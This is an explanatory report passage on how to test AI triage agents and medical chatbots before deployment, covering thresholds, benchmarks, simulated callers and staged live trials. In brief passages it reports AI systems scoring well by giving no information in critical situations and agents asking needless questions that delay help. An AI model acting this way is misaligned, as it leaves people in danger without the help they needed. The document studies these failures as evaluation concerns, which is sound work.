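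One missed emergency a day is 365 a year, yet the vendor could still quote impressive percentages. Of the 883 calls the agent doesn't transfer, 882 (99.9%) are routine. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, because this agent handles 90% of calls correctly, while one that never transferred anybody would score 98% and miss all 20 emergencies.

The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Change | Missed emergencies a day | False alarms a day | Transfers that are real |
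|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 98 | 16% |
| Sensitivity falls to 80% | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| Sensitivity rises to 99% | 0.2 | 98 | 17% |
| Specificity falls to 80% | 1 | 196 | 9% |
| Specificity rises to 99% | 1 | 10 | 66% |
| Emergencies fall to 0.5% of calls | 0.25 | 100 | 5% |
| Emergencies rise to 5% of calls | 2.5 | 95 | 33% |

Better sensitivity saves lives here, but call-takers will mostly notice specificity, because it determines how many of the transfers are false alarms. If emergencies are rare enough, even a good agent will send mostly false alarms, and staff may start to doubt the transfers, as Copenhagen's call-takers may have doubted their alerts.

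The share of emergencies can also change after a system goes live. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives*, analysed 38,523 ambulance dispatch records from Nanning, China, for patients with symptoms such as chest pain or breathlessness. The proportion with a critical outcome, such as death or failure to respond to early treatment, fell from 35.3% in 2021–2024 to 24.2% in 2025, although the patients' ages and main complaints barely changed. The share of the invented agent's alerts that were real would have dropped from 84% to 75%, even with its software, sensitivity and specificity unchanged.

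### Where to set the threshold

The rule Yamin and colleagues used for sending patients to the emergency department also works for transferring calls, and it comes from comparing the expected costs of the two choices. Let p be the probability that the call is an emergency, C<sub>under</sub> the cost of missing one and C<sub>over</sub> the cost of a false alarm. Keeping the call does harm only if it is an emergency, so the expected cost is p × C<sub>under</sub>. Transferring it wastes effort only if it is routine, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C<sub>over</sub>. Transferring is the better choice when

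p × C<sub>under</sub> > (1 − p) × C<sub>over</sub>.

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = C<sub>over</sub> / (C<sub>over</sub> + C<sub>under</sub>).

If a missed emergency is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the agent should transfer any caller whose probability of having an emergency is above p* = 1/101, or about 1%. That includes a caller who is 98% likely to have a routine problem.

C<sub>under</sub> should count only the harm that escalation would prevent, since some patients die even when help comes quickly. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply this to a model that predicts ovarian cancer before surgery. They estimate that 95% of women with a missed cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of those whose cancer is found, so finding it lowers the risk by 80 percentage points. Unnecessary surgery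 seriously harms 5%. The ratio of these harms is 80 to 5, or 16 to 1, which gives a risk threshold of about 6%.

At that threshold, the model found 98% of cancers and correctly ruled out cancer in 61% of benign tumours. A threshold of 31% gave the fewest total errors, but the model then found only 88% of cancers, while ruling out cancer in 85% of benign tumours. A developer who tunes a triage tool for overall accuracy also minimises total errors, and so treats a missed emergency as no worse than a false alarm.

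Whether the invented agent is worth using can depend on how many times worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. In the next table, each false alarm counts as 1, and call-takers are assumed never to miss an emergency themselves.

| Policy | Daily cost if a miss counts as 100 | Daily cost if a miss counts as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the agent | 198 | 1,098 |
| Send every call to a call-taker | 980 | 980 |
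| Transfer nobody | 2,000 | 20,000 |

If the county counts one missed emergency as equal to 100 false alarms, the agent is easily the best option. At 1,000 to 1, it is worse than having people answer every call. A person should then take any call with more than about a 0.1% chance of being an emergency, and the calls the agent keeps are slightly riskier than that, at one emergency in 883. The county would need a more sensitive agent, or it would have to accept more missed emergencies than it considers acceptable.

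Nobody can check the threshold from the share of transfers that are real emergencies, because that 16% is an average over all transferred callers, while the threshold concerns the caller who only just qualifies. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* (Nicholson, Funston and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a blood test for ovarian cancer. About 9% of women with a result above the cutoff have the disease, but a woman exactly at the cutoff has a risk of only about 1%.

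### Who decides how bad a miss is?

The formula needs a ratio of the harm of a missed emergency to the harm of a false alarm, and no dataset can supply one. England's health guidance body, NICE, chose its threshold for urgent cancer referrals by clinical consensus. In 2015, it lowered the threshold from 5% to 3%, weighing earlier diagnosis against patients' anxiety and an overburdened health service. If the threshold is read as such a ratio, 3% means that a delayed diagnosis counts about 32 times as much as an unnecessary referral, up from 19 times at 5%. Nicholson and colleagues would prefer different thresholds for different tests, since a cheap and harmless test justifies a lower one.

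*The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* (Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 313 Dutch GPs about acute coronary syndrome. For patients without typical symptoms, 70% would accept a 0.1–1% risk of missing it, and 75% would accept at most 50 unnecessary referrals for each real case. The researchers doubt that GPs can meet both limits using clinical judgment alone, because getting misses below 1% would mean referring nearly everyone. They conclude that science can't settle the right balance and that people outside medicine should help decide.

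Their survey, however, did not include patients. Wynants and colleagues point out that patients often value outcomes differently from doctors, and that patients' views ultimately matter more. A hospital programme described in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* shows clinical teams how many alerts to expect at several thresholds, and what share of cases each would catch, before they choose one. A county could do the same with its voice agent, and include members of the public.

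A person at home and the staff of a crowded emergency department can reasonably set different thresholds for when she should come in. Suppose a woman with chest tightness has a 3% chance of a heart attack. If she considers a missed heart attack 100 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, her threshold is 1% and she should go. But in a department where people already wait ten hours, her visit could also delay care for someone who is seriously ill. If that makes an unnecessary visit five times as bad, the ratio falls to 20 to 1 and the threshold rises to about 5%, so the staff would prefer that she stay at home.

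A public chatbot should generally use the patient's ratio, because the patient is the one asking for advice and the chatbot probably doesn't know how full the hospital is. This ratio varies between patients, and someone without insurance may fear the bill more than a small risk. If there is time, the chatbot can explain the risk and let the person decide, but it should tell someone with signs of a stroke what to do.

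Transferring callers to a call-taker before sending an ambulance can reduce the conflict between avoiding missed emergencies and avoiding false alarms. An unnecessary transfer takes a minute or two of a call-taker's time, while an unnecessary ambulance ties up a crew. An agent should therefore transfer callers at a much lower probability of an emergency than would justify an ambulance, and let the call-taker ask more questions before sending one.

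### How many test cases are enough?

A perfect test score doesn't prove that an agent never misses an emergency. If its true miss rate is m, the chance that it gets through n independent emergencies without a miss is (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which is approximately

3 / n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a test with no misses in 300 emergencies supports a claim that the miss rate is below about 1%. Supporting a claim of 0.1% requires 3,000 emergencies with no misses. The last column of the table below shows how easily the invented agent, which misses 5% of emergencies, could pass a small test.

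| Emergencies tested, with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate | Chance that an agent missing 5% would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 21% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1% | almost none |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost none |

Requiring a perfect score also has a drawback, because an agent that misses only 1 emergency in 1,000 would still fail a 300-case test about a quarter of the time. But one miss in 300 raises the highest plausible miss rate to about 1.6%, so a centre that wants to allow for bad luck should plan a larger test rather than excuse the miss afterwards.

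Collecting enough real emergencies can take a long time. The hypothetical line receives 20 emergencies a day, so it would reach 300 in 15 days and 3,000 in five months. A small county with 100 calls a day and an emergency rate of 0.5% would need more than a year and a half to reach 300. Small centres would probably have to pool their calls to collect enough.

The rule also requires independent cases, and rewording a case doesn't create a new one. ChatGPT Health sent all four of its textbook emergency patients to the emergency department in all 128 responses. If each response counted as a separate case, the highest plausible miss rate for such patients would be 2.3%. If each patient counts as one case, it is about 53%, because a system that missed half of all such emergencies would still get all four right about 6% of the time. ChatGPT Health's true miss rate is almost certainly lower than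 that, but four patients are too few to show that. The same problem affects bad results, such as the 52% under-triage figure, which came from two scenarios.

Variants add some information if the answers differ between them. With k variants of each case and n messages in total, a standard estimate of the number of independent cases is

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how similar the answers to one case's variants are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If a developer tests 20 emergencies in 15 versions each and ρ is 0.8, the 300 messages are worth about 25 cases. A perfect score would then rule out only miss rates above roughly 12%. The variants are still useful for finding out whether a friend's reassuring remark changes the advice, but they can't replace more patients.

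### How often do people miss emergencies?

People also miss many emergencies, even trained people who do this work every day. In *Recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls* (2017), Viereck, Møller and colleagues reviewed studies of 6,955 cardiac arrests and compared how call-takers performed with earlier findings on stroke. In *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage in England* (2025), Sexton, Grimley and colleagues followed 98,946 calls to NHS 111, England's urgent care line. In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* (2021), Schmieding, Mörgeli and colleagues gave 91 American adults the same written cases that an earlier study had given to 15 symptom checkers, which are apps and websites that suggest what to do about symptoms.

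| Who judged the case | Emergencies | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Call-takers | Cardiac arrests on real calls | 26% in the median study, ranging from 3% to 86% |
| Call-takers | Strokes on real calls | 34–69% |
| NHS 111 clinicians, mostly nurses | Patients whom hospitals then rated very urgent or worse | 16% |
| Symptom checkers | 15 written cases | 19% |
| Unaided lay people | The same 15 written cases | 33% |

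The studies defined recognition and misses differently, so their rates can't be ranked against each other. Some of the cardiac arrest studies counted an arrest as recognised if the call-taker chose the right dispatch code, while others looked for particular words or for CPR instructions. In the NHS 111 study, a miss meant the clinician thought the patient could wait more than six hours. Some of those patients may have got worse after the call, so a miss was not necessarily a mistake.

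The miss rate also depends on which patients are in the denominator. The 493 patients whom NHS 111 clinicians missed were 16% of those whom hospitals rated very urgent or worse, but 0.5% of all callers. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites a review that judged out-of-hours telephone triage safe for 97% of all patients, 89% of those with high urgency and 46% of high-risk groups. If a vendor compared its agent's results on difficult test cases with the 97%, the agent would look worse than it is. If it compared results on all patients with the 46%, the agent would look better than it is.

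In the study, a call handler without medical training and then a clinician assessed every NHS 111 call, each using software. The call handlers were more cautious. Of the patients who later went to an emergency department, they judged that 93.5% needed care within six hours, compared with 80.4% for the clinicians. But of the patients who call handlers said needed care within two hours, only 20.8% went to an emergency department in the next day, compared with 46.0% for clinicians. A county could choose either pattern for an AI agent by adjusting the agent's threshold.

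A Danish study, *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners*, had doctors review 1,294 recorded calls. Nurses using decision software seriously under-triaged 3.7% of callers, compared with 7.3% for GPs, but the nurses also over-triaged 9.1%. An older Dutch study, *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, had actors phone 17 out-of-hours centres with less urgent problems. Staff underestimated the urgency in 41% of calls, and none of the centres noticed that the callers were actors.

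Symptom checkers' advantage over lay people came with many false alarms. They treated 24.7% of self-care cases as emergencies, compared with 4.1% for lay people. Symptom checkers also seem to have become less cautious. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, a 2020 test on the same cases, found that they missed more than 40% of the emergencies.

Lay people's score depends on the cases. It rose to 78.6% in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, which used descriptions written by real patients. The newer chatbots in Yamin and colleagues' test clearly beat both figures, but they received complete cases, and the Oxford control group did as well as people who used chatbots.

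### Better than the alternative, or good enough?

Many researchers think an AI system should be judged against what people would otherwise do. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, argue that a mediocre tool can still help people who make poor decisions without it. They cite an earlier review's call for a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new option is at most an agreed margin worse than the current one. Rebecca Mishuris, chief health information officer at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, also compares AI tools with the group's current practice, according to the newsletter The Bandwidth.

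The humanitarian argument for this position is strong. If 32 of 100 people with emergencies would fail to recognize them on their own, a chatbot that reduced this number to 15 would spare 17 people a dangerous delay. A rule banning any tool that misses more than 5% of emergencies would leave those 17 without help.

But the people who use a chatbot don't all have the same alternative. Suppose 60 of the 100 would have relied on their own judgment and missed 32% of their emergencies, and the other 40 would have phoned a nurse who misses 10%. Together they would miss about 23 emergencies. A chatbot that misses 20% would miss 20, slightly fewer overall, but it would double the misses among the 40 people who would have called the nurse, from four to eight.

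A tool as accurate as human judgment would still fail different people. Schmieding and colleagues found little or no relationship between how hard cases were for symptom checkers and how hard they were for lay people. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, a symptom checker gave the right advice in 91% of real cases that had previously been triaged wrongly. The test left out cases that people had triaged correctly, so it can't show that the tool is better overall. But it suggests that software could be more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement for human judgment.

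The comparison also needs a decent baseline. One Italian centre in Viereck and colleagues' review recognised only 14.1% of cardiac arrests, so replacing its staff with an agent that recognised 20% could count as an improvement. Many centres may not know their own baseline. *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, another review, found that only 2 of 18 studies reported all the main measures of accuracy along with over-triage and under-triage.

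The opposing view is that an emergency service should meet a fixed minimum safety standard, whatever the alternative. Trauma care already has such limits. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* cites maximum under-triage rates of 5% from the American College of Surgeons and 10% from a Dutch health institute, but adds that no region-wide trauma system meets them without excessive over-triage. In Ontario, 63.5% of severely injured patients went first to a hospital that wasn't a trauma centre (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026, *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*). Norway defines under-triage differently, counting patients whom no trauma team met at the hospital, and its rate in 2023 was 24.0% (*The Norwegian national trauma registry*).

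Ontario and Norway kept their ambulance services running even though they missed these limits. An existing service can work towards a limit while it operates, but new software may have to meet the limit before it can be used. Holding AI to a limit that people have never met could therefore block a tool that would save lives.

AI's errors can repeat, which is still a good reason to be stricter with it. In the NHS 111 study, the odds of under-triage varied about eightfold between clinicians, so a caller whom one nurse misjudged might have fared better with another. A voice agent that mistakes a particular description of a stroke for tiredness may do so in every county that uses it. Two of the women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* raised this concern about cancer screening.

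Many people would hold AI to a stricter standard than humans. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) found in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* that staff at a Copenhagen radiology department would accept an error rate of 11.3% from humans but only 6.8% from AI. This preference matters for public trust, but it doesn't show that the lower limit would make patients safer.

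The level of a minimum standard matters as much as having one. The American Heart Association's goal is for dispatchers to recognise 75% of cardiac arrests, and Swedish dispatchers reached 79% (*Swedish dispatchers’ compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals*). The goal is so close to typical human performance that meeting it is much like matching human dispatchers. *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia* mentions a stricter proposal of 95%, limited to calls where the dispatcher can assess consciousness and breathing.

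That narrower kind of floor seems the most defensible for AI. When somebody reports that a person is unconscious and not breathing normally, the right response is clear and a miss can be fatal within minutes, so good average results shouldn't excuse an agent that gets it wrong. For less obvious emergencies, comparing the AI with the right alternative makes more sense. A voice agent on a county line should do at least as well as the call-taker it replaces, and a public chatbot should improve on what its users would have done without it.

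## What should be tested before deployment, and in what order?

A chatbot's mistakes on written test cases harm nobody, but a county that tests a voice agent on live calls is experimenting on people who may need help. The programme below therefore involves real callers only in its later stages, and a system must pass each stage before moving to the next.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | What stops progress |
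|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Role and hazards | Which calls the system must never finish alone | How often anything goes wrong | A hazard without a safeguard |
| 2. Case bank | Whether the system recognises an emergency from the facts | Whether it would obtain those facts | Any missed clear-cut emergency, or too many misses in any format |
| 3. Simulated callers | Whether it asks, corrects itself and transfers the call | How real callers behave | Any emergency call that it closes as routine |
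| 4. Lay users | Whether people tell it what matters and act on the reply | How people behave when they are truly frightened | Worse results than the service people use now |
| 5. Shadow testing | Whether it recognises emergencies in real voices and real noise | Whether its own questions and instructions work | More misses than staff, or more false alarms than they can handle |
| 6. Supervised live use | Whether the whole service works | Rare failures | A stopping rule fixed in advance |
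| 7. Monitoring and retesting | Rare failures, and changes over time | Harm that nobody follows up | A failed retest, which brings back the last approved version |

The team should fill in the last column before testing starts, because after six months of work on an agent, almost any bad result can look like bad luck.

### Deciding what the system may do

The team first lists which calls the system may finish alone, which it must pass on, and who will answer those. It then goes through a call step by step and works out what could fail. Speech recognition might mistranscribe a stroke patient's slurred words as a question about parking. The agent might correctly transfer an emergency to a line that nobody answers. Each hazard needs a safeguard, such as sending unanswered transfers to the 911 queue, and a later stage must test it.

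*Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI* (Abercrombie and Rieser, 2022) made an early proposal for setting such limits. It adapts a World Economic Forum scale that grades risk by how serious the question is and how far the reply goes, from level I for general information about a minor complaint to level IV for diagnosing or treating someone in a critical state. A developer could limit a general assistant to level I and allow a specialist medical chatbot to reach level II.

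The scheme needs software that can classify questions by how serious they are, and the researchers' software could not. A nurse labelled 2,917 questions, about half of them from a medical forum on Reddit, and the researchers trained a classifier on the labels. It gave the right label about 87% of the time. But across five test runs, it gave too low a label all 90 times that a question was serious or critical, including one from someone who felt they might faint at any moment.

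The scale also rated replies with no information as level 0, the lowest risk, no matter how ill the person was. Amazon's Alexa therefore scored well, with 61% of its exchanges at level 0. Abercrombie and Rieser acknowledge that developers may want a system to give information in a critical situation. A hazard list for emergencies should include failing to do so.

### Building the case bank

Most emergencies in the case bank should be ones a system is likely to miss. Some should be atypical, such as a heart attack that feels like indigestion. Others should develop over several messages, like vomiting that turns out to be ketoacidosis. Recordings of calls that the service's own staff misjudged are probably the best source. The bank also needs plenty of routine calls so that testers can count false alarms.

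HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, is the best-known public starting point. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 scoring criteria, and language models generated most of the conversations. HealthBench tags 482 conversations as emergency referrals. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the 453 that a majority of physicians gave the same label: 139 emergencies, 134 non-emergencies and 180 that would be emergencies only under certain conditions.

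Each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A reply's score is its total divided by the highest possible total, and negative totals count as zero. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinician whose haemophilia patient keeps bleeding and has falling blood pressure.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 |
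| Never tells the user to call for help | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 |
| Recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 |

A reply that covered the fluids and the dose but mentioned the emergency team only in its last line would earn 15 of the 25 available points, or 60%. That score would look fair, even though the reply left the most urgent step until last. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) flags safety-critical errors separately, so that good marks elsewhere can't cancel them. Developers can apply the same rule when they test with HealthBench's conversations.

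The labels and points have weaknesses too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 94.1% of the cases it analysed had exactly two physician graders, so most disagreements were one against one. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no clear reason for weighting one criterion above another. The model also writes only the final reply in each conversation, so any question it asks goes unanswered.

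A high score on the newer HealthBench Professional is even weaker evidence of how a model will perform with members of the public, because its 525 cases contain clinicians' queries (*InclusionMed*, 2026). In 115 of them, the clinician adds a second message that refines the question. *MDIA* (2026) found that a reference version of the test code passed only the last message to the model, dropping the earlier context. Anyone who reuses a public test should check what the model receives.

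*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what a triage system needs. It combines 914 cases from five sources, including HealthBench and the ChatGPT Health study, and puts them all on that study's four-level scale. Five emergency physicians rated each case that lacked a usable label. They disagreed so much about 217 cases that the team kept those separate from the accuracy test. A developer could use such cases to see whether a system asks a question or errs on the side of caution.

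Twelve models then judged the 527 clear cases in two formats. They either chose a level or replied naturally, in which case GPT-4.1 decided which level the reply conveyed.

| Model | Under-triaged, chose a level | Under-triaged, natural reply | Over-triaged, chose a level | Over-triaged, natural reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | 25.6% | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 4.9% |
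| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 16.5% | 18.2% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.4% | 35.7% | 31.3% | 2.5% |

All twelve models shifted in the same direction. The way GPT-4.1 rated the replies may explain some of the change, although its ratings matched those of human raters at least as often as the human raters matched each other. A team that tested only the first format would have picked Claude Opus 4.7 as the most accurate model, then released a chatbot that under-triaged a quarter of clear cases. The case bank should therefore include the format that users will see.

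*CARE-Bench* tests emergencies that develop over time by revealing each patient's facts in stages. You et al. ran five models on 135 of its decision points, with reasoning off or minimal. At 37 of those points, the right move was to ask for more information. The best model, GPT Sol, asked at 10 of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash asked at none.

Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of actions, initially recognised only 3 of the 37 points where it lacked enough information. When asked about this separately, it recognised 36, but it also wrongly flagged a lack of information at more than half of the 98 points where it had enough. Needless questions delay help on a phone line, so the test should count them too.

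### Simulated callers

Simulated callers can answer questions, so evaluators can use them to test a whole conversation. Results with simulated callers are poor predictors of results with real users, so a pass should only qualify an agent for the next stage of testing. A failure is more informative, because an agent that can't handle a cooperative simulated caller is unlikely to handle a real one.

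Pre-deployment tests can build on three tools from emergency services. *DispatchMAS* (Li and colleagues) simulates both ends of an emergency call. *Sim911* (Chen, Chason and colleagues, 2024) simulates callers to train new call-takers in Nashville. *EMSDialog* (Ge, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) contains generated conversations between ambulance crews, patients and bystanders.

| | Method | Validation | Main limits |
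|---|---|---|---|
| DispatchMAS | GPT-4o plays the caller and the dispatcher, with 32 types of complaint and six types of caller | Four physicians rated 100 simulated calls | No real calls, English only, one address for every caller |
| Sim911 | GPT-4o plays the caller, drawing on records of 11,841 real calls | Ten trainees and staff gave feedback, and nine found it at least as good as human-led training | Nobody measured whether trainees then did better on real calls |
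| EMSDialog | Language models turn ambulance reports into 4,414 conversations and revise them after automatic checks | One ambulance professional reviewed 43 conversations, and AI judges rated the full set | The conversations take place beside the patient, not on the phone |

A simulator can leave out the difficulty of locating a caller. Every DispatchMAS caller is at "123 Main Street", so the system can't test how an agent would handle someone on an unfamiliar road who can see only a petrol station. Sim911 draws on a list of local addresses and rejects any reply with an address that doesn't exist. A mapping service could find 99% of its addresses, compared with 61% when GPT-4o invented callers without this help.

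Simulated callers should also be difficult. When Li and colleagues told some simulated callers to resist questions, this hurt the dispatcher's rapport with the caller and the pace of the call more than the other difficulties they tried. The dispatcher got better ratings when it asked one question at a time instead of several at once. Sim911 can simulate a child caller, and one user reported that the child refused to do anything until his mother arrived. A developer should use different models for the caller and the agent, because two copies of the same model may interpret each other's messages too easily.

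A simulator can also omit the fact that makes a case an emergency. The EMSDialog conversations that the professional reviewed left out about 17% of the medical details in the original reports. If the word "sudden" is missing from a headache case, the agent will fail the test for not recognising a detail it was never given. Someone should therefore check that each simulated caller has the decisive facts and reveals them when asked.

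Ge and colleagues also measured how early a model commits to a diagnosis and how often it needlessly changes it. They tested on 60 conversations, largely role-play between people. A small model without special training was right only 38% of the time when it first committed, with an average confidence of 89%. Training on real and synthetic conversations raised this accuracy to about 77%. The same measure would suit a voice agent, because one that decides too early that a call is about parking may stop checking for an emergency.

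### What to score in a conversation

The behaviours below matter at every stage that involves a conversation. Li and colleagues' questionnaire for physicians covered several of them, including whether the dispatcher confirmed the location and handled resistance calmly.

| Behaviour | How to test it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the first correct action | Count the seconds and sentences between the first sign of danger and the transfer or the instruction to call | Explanations or needless questions come first |
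| Asking for location | Use landmarks, flat numbers, moving cars and callers who aren't sure | The agent passes on an address without reading it back |
| The right emergency number | Place users in several countries, including ones they are only visiting | The number is wrong, incomplete or missing |
| Recovery after a misunderstanding | Have the caller correct a misheard word or refuse a question | The agent keeps the wrong fact or repeats itself |
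| Consistency across paraphrases | Describe one emergency in ten ways, some without any alarming words | The urgency changes when the facts haven't |
| Languages and accents | Have people who speak that way make the same calls | One group waits longer or has more missed emergencies |
| Report by a bystander | Let the caller see the patient but know nothing about them | The agent records a guess as a fact |
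| Report by a child | Have the caller give a first name and ask for a parent | The agent waits for an adult or uses words the child can't follow |
| Handover quality | Ask the call-taker what is wrong, and where, after the transfer | The call-taker has to start again or lacks a vital fact |
| Behaviour during an outage | Cut the connection mid-call, and flood the line with calls | The caller hears silence or loses their place in the queue |

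Language tests need real speakers because a model may imitate limited English too mildly. Li and colleagues compared 40 calls in which simulated callers used short phrases and broken English with 40 fluent calls and found no significant difference. But all the callers wrote in English, so the result doesn't show how an agent would handle a Vietnamese speaker, an interpreter or a caller who switches between languages.

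The team should report each behaviour separately. An agent that is excellent with adults and useless with children would still score well on average, because few callers are children.

### Real people, short of time

In the fourth stage, people without medical training contact the system about a staged emergency. A silent video is a better prompt than a written description, which supplies the words they need. Someone who watches an actor slump to one side has to decide what to mention and how to describe it. Half of the participants could be given only two minutes, perhaps while a second person interrupts them.

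The team should randomly assign participants to the new system or to whatever they would use without it, such as a call-taker or a search engine. It should judge the system by whether participants get the right help and how soon. Participants' opinions of the system are a poor substitute, as the Oxford experiment showed.

Time pressure can expose faults that a slower test would miss. If the chatbot's instruction to call an ambulance is in the fourth paragraph, a participant with ten minutes may find it, while one with two minutes may stop reading before reaching it. But even rushed volunteers know that the patient is an actor, so this stage can show that a design fails under mild pressure but can't establish that it will work for someone whose child has stopped breathing.

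### Listening to real calls without acting

Shadow testing should start with recorded calls, which a team can replay repeatedly. In *Potential of LLMs in Supporting Call-taking Processes of Emergency Dispatch Centers*, Franke, Reuter-Oppermann and Mentler (2026) had GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort transcripts of emergency calls by how critical they were. Both models did well without detailed guidelines and significantly better with good ones. A centre could write guidelines to suit local conditions. It should also test its agent on the audio, because clean transcripts leave out the speech-recognition errors that real callers would face.

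Recordings also make a voice agent look better than it is. If the call-taker asks about breathing, for example, the agent hears the answer without having to think of the question. The team can partly correct for this by stopping each recording before the call-taker's first medical question and checking what the agent would say next, but the team still won't know how the caller would have replied.

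Live shadow testing adds the current mix of calls and the strain of busy hours. The agent's output stays hidden, and staff later compare it with the call-takers' decisions, ambulance records and repeat calls from the same address. They should review disagreements the same day and call back anyone who may still be in danger, even though this is an exception to the rule that the test must not affect callers.

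Good results here show only that the system can recognise emergencies. As the Copenhagen trial showed, accurate alerts may not change what call-takers do.

### Live use with a supervisor

The best example to follow for supervised live use is a study of Google's AMIE, a chatbot that takes a patient's history and suggests possible diagnoses. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested it with 100 patients before their urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every chat through a shared screen and had to interrupt if the patient or others were at immediate risk of harm, if the chat was distressing the patient or could cause clinical harm, or if the patient wanted to stop. After ten patients, the team paused recruitment and reviewed all the data before continuing.

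The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but they spoke up three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was in the future. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to see a clinician at the practice.

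These results don't show that AMIE can handle an emergency. Clinic staff had screened out patients who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. There were no stops in 100 chats, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The team switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats because of delays, so the rate for either model alone could be as high as about 6%. Google's parent company paid for the study.

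The study is more useful for the problems it uncovered. Two patients had to leave because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy or a mental health problem instead of the complaint in their booking. People who ring a non-emergency line will sometimes also want to discuss a different problem from the one they first give. In 16 of 60 surveys, the clinician said they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's summary or transcript before the appointment, so even a perfect handover can fail if it arrives when the clinician can't read it. Real patients also rated AMIE lower than actors had in earlier studies, particularly on trust.

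Other services supervise less closely. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French insurer Alan whose replies a physician must rate within 15 minutes, and Therabot, whose staff monitor every response and contact patients when something goes wrong. That may be fast enough for a minor complaint such as a rash, but the supervisor on an emergency line has to listen live and be able to take over, so a centre shouldn't expect to save staff time at this stage.

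### Retesting after each update

An update is any change that could alter what a caller experiences, including new instructions, different speech software or a new transfer rule. In Sim911, nearly all of the improvement in addresses disappeared when the researchers switched off the retrieval of stored call data, even though the model stayed the same. Brodeur and colleagues expected their change of model to make little difference, and they may well have been right, but an emergency service should test a new model before switching to it.

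The team can rerun the case bank and the simulated callers, then replay the recorded calls. It should compare the old and new versions case by case, because equal totals can include different errors. If the old version missed three callers with vague chest pain and the new one misses three who report an unconscious person, the miss rate is the same but the new version is much more dangerous. The bank also needs fresh cases that the developer has never seen, or the system may gradually improve only on the test.

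Between updates, staff should listen to a random sample of the calls the agent closed and find out what happened to the callers. The vendor should keep the last approved version ready to restore, and keep older versions in case a missed emergency needs investigating.

### A test plan for a non-emergency line

The hypothetical line gets 1,000 calls a day, of which 20 are emergencies. Suppose an audit of old recordings shows that call-takers miss 3% of emergencies, and the county wants an agent that does at least as well.

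| Stage | What the county does | What the agent needs to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limits the agent to parking, noise complaints and requests for records | A safeguard for every hazard, with someone responsible for it |
| 2 | Tests 300 separate emergencies and 700 routine calls, as text and as audio | In each format, at most 3 misses, none involving an unconscious person, and at most 70 false alarms |
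| 3 | Runs 60 of the emergencies with five kinds of simulated caller | No emergency closed as routine |
| 4 | Has 200 residents report a staged emergency, half to the agent and half to a call-taker | No clear disadvantage for the agent's callers, with or without a time limit |
| 5 | Runs the agent silently for 15 days, which should include about 300 emergencies | At most 3 misses and false alarms on at most 10% of routine calls |
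| 6 | Gives the agent 200 calls a day for 20 days, with a call-taker listening to each | No breach of the stopping rules |
| 7 | Reviews 100 closed calls a week and retests after every change | No new type of missed emergency |

Three misses in 300 would support a claim that the true miss rate is below 3%, but four would not. With 100 people in each group, the trial with residents is less precise. It would reveal a serious problem but could easily fail to detect a small one.

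The sixth stage needs two stopping rules. If the agent fails to transfer a call about an unconscious person, the county stops the stage immediately. It pauses the stage after the supervisor has had to step in three times on other emergencies. There should be about 80 emergencies in the 20 days, so it is possible to calculate how the second rule would affect different agents.

| Agent's true miss rate | Chance of a pause within 20 days |
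|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 3% | 43% |
| 5% | 77% |

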